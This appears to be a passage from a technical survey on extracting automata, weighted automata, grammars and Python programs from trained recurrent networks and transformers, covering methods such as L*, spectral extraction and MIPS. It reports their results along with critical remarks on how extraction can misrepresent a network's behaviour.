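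Weiss and colleagues tested 54 networks in all, 27 GRUs and 27 LSTMs, trained on random DFAs with five or ten states. In 36 cases, the extracted DFA was identical to the one that generated the training data. However, 22 runs reached the time limit, so at least four of the 36 matching DFAs came from runs that had not finished checking them. In one run, the method stopped too early and returned a two-state DFA that matched its LSTM poorly. They suggest making the first split finer when this happens.

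### Counterexamples that random strings miss

A simpler way to answer an equivalence query is to try random strings. This works badly when very few strings belong to the language. Weiss and colleagues demonstrated this with balanced parentheses, where the strings can also contain the letters a to z. A random four-symbol string from this alphabet is "(())" about once in 615,000 tries.

A DFA can recognize this language only up to a fixed nesting depth. The researchers trained a GRU and an LSTM on nearly 45,000 strings each, with nesting up to depth 11, and ran L* for 400 seconds with each method of finding counterexamples. They measured fidelity on the training strings.

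| Network | Source of counterexamples | Depth reached | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

With the partition, the first counterexamples for the GRU were "))", "(())" and "((()))", all found within about two seconds, and L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each new one. Random sampling took over 30 seconds to find its first nested example, "(()i)ma", and then found no more. The researchers also tried k-means with up to 100 clusters. The best DFAs it produced roughly handled nesting to depth 3 but accepted some unbalanced strings.

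For the GRU, L* proposed correct DFAs for deeper and deeper nesting until one of the last counterexamples, an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. The network had made this mistake despite classifying its whole training set correctly. The next DFA had to reproduce the mistake, so it was no longer correct for any depth.

### Finding a network's mistakes

Every counterexample is a string the network has processed, so someone who knows the intended language can also use the method to find the network's errors. Weiss and colleagues found such errors "annoyingly frequent", even in networks that had scored 100% on large test sets.

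One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", neither of which has an @ sign. The program that generated the correct addresses never made one shorter than nine characters, which may be why the network misclassified short strings. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start, and k-means produced a DFA that rejected everything.

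The method could not describe this network, though. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, then ran out of time before finishing the next one. On the training strings, the 134-state DFA did little better than chance. The network's answers justified every state in it, but the DFA captured only a small part of the network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could describe this network.

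Another LSTM was trained to recognize strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters anywhere among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. L* proposed the correct DFA for this language after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. With a one-minute time limit, the extraction would have returned the correct DFA and given no sign that the network differed from it.

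After 400 seconds the DFA for this network had 118 states. It agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random strings. Almost no random string belongs to this language, as with Tomita's first two languages, so the agreement on random strings is weaker evidence than it seems. The agreement on the training set is better evidence, because half of those strings were correct examples.

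A GRU trained on simple lists in the JSON data format had the same kind of fault. It accepted unfinished lists such as "[0,F", which lacks a closing bracket. The DFA extracted from it had reached 441 states by the time limit and agreed with the network on the training set and on random strings of every length tested. A DFA that large is probably too complicated for a person to read, but the short counterexamples are useful because someone repairing the network can add strings like them to the training data.

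### Tests guided by the current proposal

The quality of the extracted automaton depends on how thoroughly the equivalence query searches for counterexamples. Muškardin and colleagues replaced the partition with conformance testing in experiments first published in 2022 and also reported in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024). Engineers use conformance testing to check whether software behaves like a given finite-state model. It doesn't use the network's internals, and it chooses test strings based on the structure of the automaton L* currently proposes.

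Most of the tests came from the random-W method, which builds each string from a prefix known to lead to some state of the proposal, some random symbols, and a suffix that distinguishes the proposal's states from one another. Because the method can start from any state, it tests the states more evenly than purely random strings do. In Tomita's first language, which allows only 1s, a random string usually contains a 0 within its first few symbols. After that the correct DFA can only reject, so nearly all of the remaining symbols test the same state.

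Muškardin compared this with Weiss and colleagues' partition and with Mayr and Yovine's random-string method, which offers a statistical guarantee (covered in a later section). All the networks had two layers of 50 units and made no errors on their training and validation strings. Each extraction was limited to 500 seconds.

| Tomita language | States in the correct DFA | Partition | Random strings | Conformance testing |
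|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Conformance testing found strings that the network misclassified for every language except the fourth, while the partition found such strings only for the sixth. For the seventh, the partition stopped at two states, fewer than the language requires. Weiss and colleagues recovered the textbook DFA from each of their Tomita networks, but those networks may also have had errors that the partition missed.

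Muškardin treats the largest DFA as the most accurate because L* adds states only in response to the network's answers. More states show that the search has discovered more of the network's behaviour, but a large unfinished DFA can still describe the network poorly. The email network's 134-state DFA, for example, had close to chance accuracy on ordinary strings. Muškardin acknowledges that size is not an ideal measure and therefore also used conformance testing to look for counterexamples to DFAs that the other methods had accepted.

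On a network trained on balanced parentheses, the partition method stopped after two counterexamples. The random-W method then found further errors in the resulting DFA, taking 0.4 to 4.8 seconds for each. A variant that mostly chooses symbols that change the proposed DFA's state, here parentheses, found each error in about 0.03 seconds or less. Both methods also refuted the DFA learned using random strings.

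In another run on Tomita's third language, random testing needed 33,929 strings to refute the correct five-state DFA, while conformance testing needed 1,428. One disagreement in roughly 34,000 random strings suggests that the DFA's fidelity on such strings is above 99.99%, so states beyond these five describe very rare exceptions. The five-state DFA is therefore better for understanding the network's usual behaviour, but finding the network's mistakes requires further testing.

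If a network's language isn't regular, the counterexamples may never run out, so the user has to decide when to stop. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) point out that KV, another algorithm that learns from queries, needs n rounds to learn a DFA with n states, so the user can stop it while the DFA is still small. L* usually takes fewer rounds but can add many states in a single round. Their entry, which used both algorithms, won TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers.

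### Transformers

L* needs only answers to its queries, so it works unchanged on a transformer. The partition is harder to adapt because a transformer has no single state vector from which the search could continue.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer. Their transformers are small versions of BERT, which reads a whole text at once and can classify it. The recurrent network learns to give the same answers as BERT and to end each string with a state vector close to the one BERT uses to compute its answer. They then apply Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network.

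The DFA matched the transformer perfectly on eight of the 16 languages, including Tomita languages 1, 2, 4 and 7. For language 4, the extracted DFA was identical to the correct one. The table shows results for the other eight languages. The second column gives the transformer's accuracy, the third how often the imitating network agreed with the transformer, and the last the DFA's fidelity to the transformer.

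| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Imitating network's agreement | DFA's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested pairs of 0 and 1, up to depth 2 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Nested pairs of 0 and 1, up to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
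| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

In the parity row, the DFA matches the transformer almost perfectly, even though it comes from the imitating network, which matches the transformer only half the time. If the researchers measured both on the same strings, the DFA must disagree with the imitating network on almost half of them. The transformer, which failed to learn parity, may have given nearly every string the same answer, and the extraction may have stopped at a one-state DFA that does the same. The results for Tomita 6 have a similar gap. A high score in the last column therefore doesn't always mean that the method worked as intended.

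Zhang and colleagues also found that the DFAs for the harder languages had about 30 states, although a person could write one with only a few. They take this as evidence that transformers memorise particular sequences instead of learning the underlying rule. The evidence is weak, because a recurrent network imitating the transformer answered the queries. Weiss and colleagues' guarantee that every state is justified applies to that recurrent network, so some of the 30 states may come from errors in its imitation.

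In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue that the imitating network is unnecessary. They use the transformer's final vector, from which it computes its answer in a single step, as the state vector. To find the state a symbol leads to, they rerun the transformer on the whole string with that symbol added. They also extend L* to Moore machines, whose states here carry labels instead of game actions. In their first experiment the label was the state itself, so the transformers learned to predict the target machine's state after every symbol.

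The transformers were very small, with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers. Three were trained for each language on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, then tested on the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's fidelity | Runs that gave the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
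| Moves along a row of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Moves along a row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Nested pairs of 0 and 1, up to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity row shows that it can also do so when the transformer has not. On average, the parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long strings they did no better than guessing. Yet two of the three extractions returned a perfect parity machine. The search compares short strings first and stops once it finds no conflict, so it never reached the lengths at which the transformers failed. Omlin and Giles's DFAs also outperformed their networks on long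 strings, but the gap here is much larger.

A second experiment used the extracted machines to explain a failure. Some earlier studies had trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. Many languages have a "garbage" state, and a machine that enters it can never accept the string. In the language of strings made only of 1s, any 0 leads to this state. No accepted string passes through it, so a transformer trained only on accepted strings gets no examples of it.

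The transformers trained this way on only 1s scored 0% on the last ten positions of the test strings, but the extracted machines matched the transformers 100% of the time. Each machine was the target without its garbage state, which leaves a single state that accepts everything. The machines for strings that start with 1 also lacked the garbage state and had perfect fidelity. The method failed on nested pairs up to depth 2: all three runs reached the 30-second limit, and fidelity was 62%. The two row-of-squares languages have no garbage state, and transformers learned them from accepted strings alone at least as well as before.

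A common way of scoring transformers can hide this fault. In many studies, the transformer predicts which symbols may come next, and a string counts as rejected as soon as it contains a symbol that the transformer did not predict. Predictions after that symbol do not affect the score. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a transformer can therefore get a perfect score without representing the garbage state, even though the machine it has learned recognises a different language.

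## Weighted automata and context-free grammars

A DFA can describe a network that gives yes-or-no answers, but most recurrent networks output numbers. A language model, for example, gives a probability for every possible next symbol. To describe one with a DFA, we would need a cut-off, such as accepting a string if every symbol in it had a probability above 0.1. A symbol with a probability of 0.11 would then count the same as one with 0.9. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) avoids this loss of information by extracting weighted automata, which assign a number to each sequence.

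### What a weighted automaton computes

A weighted automaton with n states has a start vector α of n numbers, an n × n matrix M for each symbol, and an end vector β of n numbers. Its value on a string w₁w₂…wₖ is the product

f(w₁w₂…wₖ) = α · M(w₁) · M(w₂) · … · M(wₖ) · β

With a single state, the vectors and matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose a model writes the symbol a with probability 0.5, writes b with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.2, whatever came before. Then α = 1, M(a) = 0.5, M(b) = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and the string ab has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

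With more states, the automaton carries a vector of weights from step to step, so it can be partly in several states at once. A DFA is the special case in which one state always has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

Two states are enough to count the a's in a string of any length:

```
α = [1 0]     M(a) = [1 1]     M(b) = [1 0]     β = [0]
                     [0 1]            [0 1]         [1]
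```

After k a's the vector is (1, k), and multiplying by β gives k. If M(b) subtracted 1 just as M(a) adds 1, the value would be the number of a's minus the number of b's, which a DFA can track only up to a fixed limit.

### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function on strings is an infinite table with a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s. The entry is the function's value on ps, the two strings joined together. This is the top corner of the table for the function that counts a's:

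| Prefix | (empty) | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

L*, the query algorithm from the previous section, fills in the same kind of table with accept and reject, and adds a state for every distinct row. It would never finish on this table, because each additional a gives a new row. But every row is a linear combination of the rows for a and the empty string, so the matrix has rank 2. The row for aa is twice the row for a minus the row for the empty string, and in general the row for a prefix with k a's is k times the row for a minus (k − 1) times the row for the empty string.

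A theorem from the 1970s, which Ayache and colleagues credit to Carlyle and Paz and to Fliess, generalizes this. A weighted automaton can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. The rank equals the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

### Spectral extraction

The proof of the theorem also gives a way to build the automaton from a finite block of the table. Ayache and colleagues use it on a trained network as follows:

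1. Choose some prefixes and suffixes by generating random strings and taking all their beginnings and endings.
2. Run the network on every prefix joined to every suffix. This fills a block H. For each symbol, also fill a second block with that symbol inserted between prefix and suffix.
3. Factorise H into a tall matrix P times a wide matrix S. Singular value decomposition does this by splitting H into components ordered by size. Keep the largest r components, which gives an automaton with r states.
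4. Undo the factors to obtain the automaton. The start vector is the row of H for the empty prefix times the inverse of S, the end vector is the inverse of P times the column for the empty suffix, and each symbol's matrix is the inverse of P times that symbol's block times the inverse of S. (If P and S are not square, a pseudo-inverse takes the place of the inverse.)

For the counting function, the empty string and a are enough as both prefixes and suffixes. If we take the simplest factorisation, with P as the identity matrix and S = H, the result is:

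```
H = [0 1]     block for a = [1 2]     M(a) = [ 0 1]
    [1 2]                   [2 3]            [-1 2]
```

The start vector, the end vector and M(b) are unchanged, but M(a) is different. After k a's the vector is (1 − k, k), which still gives k. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that minimal weighted automata, unlike minimal DFAs, are not unique in general. The states that spectral extraction returns therefore depend partly on how we factorised the block, so it would be a mistake to read each one as a distinct situation that the network recognises.

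A real network's block usually has full rank because the network's outputs don't fit a small automaton exactly, so the user has to choose r. A smaller r gives a simpler but less accurate automaton. The method can also need many queries. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 18 symbols, the blocks have about 12 million entries, although many of these correspond to the same string.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRU networks trained on 48 artificial datasets from a competition called PAutomaC and on two real ones, English verbs spelled letter by letter and fuel-consumption signals from trucks. The artificial data came from probabilistic machines with 6 to 73 states. Two measures matter most here:

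- The perplexity ratio compares how well the network and the automaton predict the true source. At 1 they do equally well, and below 1 the automaton does worse.
- NDCG compares the automaton's five most likely next symbols with the network's own top five. A score of 1 is perfect, and the top places count most.

The automata nearly matched the networks' perplexity on all but two of the artificial datasets. The rankings were less consistent, with an NDCG above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 datasets with listed test scores but below 0.8 on 12. The table shows four of these datasets, with the best setting for each measure.

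| PAutomaC dataset | Perplexity ratio | NDCG | Test strings with a negative "probability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 25% |
| 34 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 41% |
| 35 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 37% |

The last column reflects a known weakness of the method, which is that the product of matrices can be negative. Ayache and colleagues replaced negative values with a tiny positive number. On dataset 34 this hardly affected perplexity, because perplexity weights each string by its probability and the affected strings were very unlikely. The ratio also measures accuracy, since it compares both models with the true source. NDCG is closer to a measure of fidelity, and it shows that the automaton for dataset 34 describes its network poorly.

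Small automata sometimes worked well. A five-state automaton for dataset 24 scored above 0.998 on both measures. For the truck data, the automata reached a perplexity of 1.35, where the best possible was 1.25.

### Networks that are already weighted automata

Spectral extraction is exact for one class of recurrent network. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that a linear second-order network with n hidden units computes the same functions on strings of symbols as a weighted automaton with n states. Without a sigmoid or other nonlinear function, reading a symbol multiplies the state vector by that symbol's weight matrix, as in the formula for f. If no weighted automaton matches an ordinary recurrent network, however many states the automaton has, the cause must therefore be the network's nonlinear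 units.

Transformers are further from this form. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) reduce a transformer with one attention layer to a weighted automaton. They first express the transformer as a recurrent network, which can compute attention's weighted average over positions by updating a running total of the weights and a running mean. (The published construction mistakenly divides by the total again at the end, although the running mean already includes that division.) They then apply spectral extraction to the recurrent network, using every string up to some length as a prefix and as a suffix.

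With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a length limit of one token already gives a block of 2.5 billion entries. The automaton can also only approximate the transformer, even in very simple cases. If attention gives every position equal weight, the layer can compute the share of a's in a string. For a prefix of one a and n − 1 b's, followed by a suffix of m b's, that share is 1/(n + m). Every square block of a table of these values has full rank, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank and no weighted automaton computes the function exactly.

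### Probabilistic automata from queries

A weighted automaton is harder to read than a DFA because it is more expressive. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore extracts probabilistic DFAs. A probabilistic DFA is always in exactly one state, and each state has a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. It can never produce a negative probability.

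Adapting L* to weighted automata requires two changes. First, the table records the probability of a string's last symbol given everything before it, rather than the probability of the whole string. Whole-string probabilities are close to zero for all long strings, which would make those strings look alike. Second, two rows count as equal if no two corresponding entries differ by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. A network rarely makes exactly the same prediction twice, so if rows had to match exactly, L* would keep adding states forever.

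This kind of equality is not transitive. With t = 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. After filling the table, the program therefore groups the rows so that every two rows in a group match and each symbol leads from all the rows in a group to the same group. Each group becomes a state, whose probabilities are the average of its rows, weighted by how likely each row's prefix is. For the equivalence query, the program samples up to 500 strings and looks for a prefix after which the automaton's and the network's predictions differ by more than t.

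A user can stop the extraction at any time, and the automaton's predictions will be within t of the network's for every string in the table. But small differences compound over a string. If the network gives each symbol in a 20-symbol string a probability of 0.6 and the automaton gives each 0.5, their probabilities for the whole string differ by a factor of 38.

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two-layer LSTMs trained on ten datasets from another competition, SPiCe, on probabilistic versions of the Tomita languages, and on three small languages with "unbounded history". In those three, no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to determine the next symbol's probabilities. They measured error as the share of positions where the automaton and the network disagree on the most likely next symbol, which is 100% minus fidelity on that prediction. They compared their method with spectral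 extraction and with n-grams, tables that predict the next symbol from the last few symbols, up to five in these tests.

| Dataset (number of symbols) | L* with tolerance | Spectral | n-gram | States, L* with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 (4) | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 4,988 |
| SPiCe 1 (20) | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 152 |
| SPiCe 2 (10) | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 962 |
| SPiCe 3 (10) | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 675 |
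| SPiCe 4, English verbs (33) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 4,999 |
| SPiCe 6 (60) | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 5,000 |
| SPiCe 14 (27) | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 4,999 |
| Unbounded history 1 (2) | 0% | 0% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Unbounded history 2 (5) | 0% | 0.2% | 12.0% | 5 |
| Unbounded history 3 (2) | 0% | 0% | 18.9% | 4 |

The L* method recovered the exact structure of the original automaton for all three unbounded-history languages and all seven Tomita languages. Its automata for the unbounded-history languages had four to nine states, while the best spectral automata had 44 to 80.

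On the data from language, software and biology, n-grams matched the network much more closely than the L* automata did. The L* automata disagreed with the network at 30% to 65% of positions and the n-grams at 8% to 44%, although the n-grams came from five million sampled strings and had up to 187,000 entries. The L* runs on these datasets all stopped at their limit of about 5,000 states without finding an automaton that passed the check, and the automata they produced were too large to read and too inaccurate to be faithful to the network.

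The results also depend on the tolerance t. On SPiCe 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, the method accepted a single-state automaton that disagreed with the network at 37.6% of positions. The 152-state automaton in the table came from a tolerance of 0.05 and no cut-off for rare strings.

### Regression on the network's states

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of L* to extract general weighted automata. This version, which builds on work by Balle and Mohri, adds a state only when a row of the table is not a weighted sum of existing rows. The same test determines the rank of a Hankel matrix.

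Their main contribution is a better search for counterexamples, which are strings for which the outputs of the network and the proposed automaton differ by at least 0.05. After reading a string, the network has a state vector and the automaton has a vector of weights. The program fits a regression that predicts the automaton's vector from the network's. It then extends strings one symbol at a time, giving priority to those whose predicted vectors are far from those of strings it has already checked. It stops extending a string once it has checked more than M others with nearby predicted vectors.

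To test this, Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols, and trained two-layer LSTMs with 50 units to imitate them. With M = 5, the mean squared error between the extracted automaton and the network was 0.00044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on outputs that ranged from 0 to 1. A plain search that tried strings in order of length had a slightly lower error, 0.00042, and took about the same time.

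The regression helped when the training strings left out certain patterns, such as a letter that reappears after a different one. The version with M = 2 then had the lowest average error. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from strings with the excluded patterns, on which the network's behaviour is unpredictable. But they measured the error only on strings that follow the same restriction, so the low error does not show how well the automaton describes the network on other strings.

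The extracted automata typically had a few times as many states as the originals. For originals with 20 states and 15 symbols, they averaged 38 states. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor.

### Text made of words

The SPiCe datasets have at most 60 symbols, but ordinary text has thousands of different words, and a weighted automaton needs a matrix for each. With 20 states and 10,000 words, there are 200,000 combinations of state and word, most of which never occur in the training text. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) presents a method that clusters the network's outputs into states, counts the transitions between them for each word, and fills in the missing transitions by a separate rule. The method also adjusts the matrices to retain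 some information from the previous state, so that an unfamiliar word doesn't erase the context. A follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), adds artificial variations of the training sentences to produce more transitions to count.

These repairs make the automaton usable on text. However, the filled-in transitions come from the rule, not from observing the network, so they are weak evidence of how the network handles rare words.

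### Grammars from a growing sequence of automata

Nesting is difficult for finite automata of either kind because deeper nesting always requires more states. Okudono and colleagues also trained a network to score strings by the depth of their parentheses, with unbalanced strings scoring 0. The extracted automata handled depth one with M = 5 and depth two with M = 15.

A context-free grammar can describe nesting of any depth. It is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string, which may contain the same symbol. The grammar S → ab, S → aSb generates ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, because each use of the second rule adds an a before S and a b after it.

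*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) recovers context-free grammars from the sequence of DFAs that L* proposes while learning from the network. For the language aⁿbⁿ, the first DFA might accept only ab, the second ab and aabb, and the third also aaabbb. Each DFA contains the previous one, with a new path for ab inserted between an a and a b. The algorithm identifies the repeated piece and the state where it joins, and records a rule that inserts another ab between the a and b of the most recently added ab. It then converts the rules into a grammar.

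Pieces can also form loops, which covers brackets that repeat side by side, as in ()(), and opening and closing markers several symbols long. But the method covers only a subclass of context-free grammars and depends on the proposals growing in a regular way. They often don't, because the network may have learned the language imperfectly and L* can add irregularities. The GRU in the previous section, for example, accepted an unbalanced string. The algorithm therefore has to tolerate some noise.

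The resulting grammar is also meant to differ from the network. Yellin and Weiss note that a network with fixed precision can learn nesting only to a fixed depth, and they want a grammar that extends what it learned to any depth. This is extraction for accuracy in Zhou's terms. The grammar is a reasonable guess at the rule behind the training data, but it does not show that the network follows that rule. Yellin and Weiss cite a conjecture by Sennhauser and Berwick that LSTMs learn a statistical approximation instead.

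### Tree automata

Barbot and colleagues (2021) took another approach, which *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) describes and extends. The user first declares which symbols open a level of nesting, which close one and which do neither. This excludes languages such as palindromes, where the same letter opens a level in the first half of the string and closes one in the second.

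The method then turns each well-matched string into a tree. An opening symbol gets two branches: the left one holds whatever is inside the pair, and the right one starts with the matching closing symbol, followed by the rest of the string. A tree automaton works from the ends of the branches to the top and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states below it. For balanced parentheses, two states are enough:

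| Node | States below it | State of the node |
|---|---|---|
| End of a branch | none | balanced |
| ) | balanced | closing |
| ( | balanced on the left, closing on the right | balanced |

The automaton accepts a tree if the top node is "balanced", and it rejects any tree containing a combination not in the table. Combining the last two rows gives the grammar rule S → (S)S, and the first row gives the rule that S can be empty.

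A version of L* for trees learns such an automaton by querying the network. Barbot and colleagues look for counterexamples with random strings and a guided search through the recurrent network's state space. da Silva and Yovine use random trees instead, so their version also works on transformers. They tested it on Barbot and colleagues' 15 languages, answering queries from the languages themselves instead of from trained networks, and got automata with one to four states. These runs test the learning algorithm but not how well it handles a network's errors.

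Their more important finding is that the original method can return the correct grammar for a network that also accepts strings outside it. The method rejects any tree that doesn't correspond to a well-matched string, without running the network on it. da Silva and Yovine added that check and applied both versions to a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced parentheses. After 136 queries, the original version returned the two-state automaton and exactly the right grammar, yet the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-matched strings that came up during the run. When the learner used these answers, it went on to try 12,001 ill-matched strings. The transformer accepted 9,535 of them, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones.

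The 79% shows that the transformer had not learned to reject unbalanced strings, which is what makes the task hard, but it does not estimate how often the transformer errs, because the learner chose those strings. The original method would have returned a perfect grammar even for a network that accepted every string. The revised version records the errors in its 53-state tree automaton, but the grammar it produces still omits them and agrees with the original grammar on every well-matched string tested.

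## Python code and formulas from small networks

An automaton lists its transitions one at a time, so even a simple rule can need a long table. Suppose a network reads whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the sum of the last two. An automaton needs 100 states to remember the previous number, with 100 transitions from each. A program can store the previous number in a variable and add it to the current one.

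*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and then automatically converts the network into Python code.

### Finding a small network and simplifying it

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can do the task. Each network has one part that updates the state vector and another that computes the output from it. MIPS tries larger and larger networks, up to 128 state units, training five of each size from different starting weights, until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right. It then checks whether any of the smaller sizes it skipped also work.

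The weights of the chosen network usually still look random, partly because many different sets of weights give the same outputs. For example, a network with one state unit can compute a running total by adding each input to its state. If we make it add twice each input and halve the state before output, the weights change but the answers don't. With several units, we can also rotate or stretch the state vector. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights in five steps:

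1. Rescale the state vector so that it varies equally in every direction, which makes the later calculations more stable.
2. Change coordinates so that each state unit depends on as few others as possible. (This puts the weight matrix in Jordan normal form.)
3. Use the remaining freedom to simplify how the input enters the state.
4. Remove constants that have no effect on later states, and adjust the output part to compensate.
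5. Round every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

These steps can greatly simplify the final program. When the task is to sum the last five numbers, the program extracted without them has updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the steps, each of the five variables holds one of the numbers, and the program adds them up.

### From state vectors to bits and integers

The clustering methods for DFAs give each cluster of state vectors an arbitrary name. MIPS also looks for a pattern in the clusters' positions, because such a pattern can show that the network stores whole numbers or bits.

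Suppose a network has one state unit, whose values are always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. Every value is therefore a multiple of 1.5 plus a fixed offset of 0.2:

- 1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
- 3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
- 6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
- 7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

MIPS can now replace the four values with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. It skips 3 because that state never came up in the examples. The numbering is partly arbitrary, since we could also start from 0 or count downwards, so some extracted programs contain odd constants. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

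With more state units, the vectors form a slanted grid (a lattice), and MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of its cells. Real state vectors are slightly off the grid, so MIPS accepts small remainders. It tries many tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the points.

If the vectors instead form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, MIPS can treat them as one, two or three bits. It tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 2 × 10¹³ for sixteen. This may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits, which takes eight states, but not for the last four, which takes sixteen.

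The network is now a set of lookup tables that give the next state and the output as integers or bits. For bits, MIPS writes a formula listing every combination that gives a 1. If only the number of 1s matters, it also writes a condition on that number and keeps the shorter of the two. For integers, it first tries a weighted sum with whole-number weights. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

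### The extracted adder

MIPS extracted a short program from a network trained to add two ten-bit binary numbers. The version below does the same calculation, with clearer names and fewer intermediate variables:

```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        x = first[i]
        y = second[i]
        output = carry ^ x ^ y
        carry = carry + x + y > 1
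        answer.append(output)
    return answer
```

The inputs `first` and `second` are the two numbers, lowest bit first, and `x` and `y` are their bits at each step. The network's state vectors form four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits: the latest output bit and the carry. Only the carry affects later steps, so this version passes only the carry to the next step. The carry starts at 0, and `answer` collects the output bits.

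The line for `output` computes the output bit. The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so the result is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The next line computes the new carry, which is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. The program then adds the output bit to the answer. To add 3 and 3, which are both 110 with the lowest bit first, the program goes through these steps:

| Step | Carry in | Bit of first number | Bit of second number | Output bit | Carry out |
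|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output 011 is 6, again with the lowest bit first. This is standard column addition, known in electronics as a ripple-carry adder.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds correctly. The proof requires inputs of exactly ten bits, although they describe the result as covering "any" binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so they could also have checked the network on every pair. This would have been useful because the proof covers only the program, and a test batch of 65,536 examples includes at most a sixteenth of the pairs.

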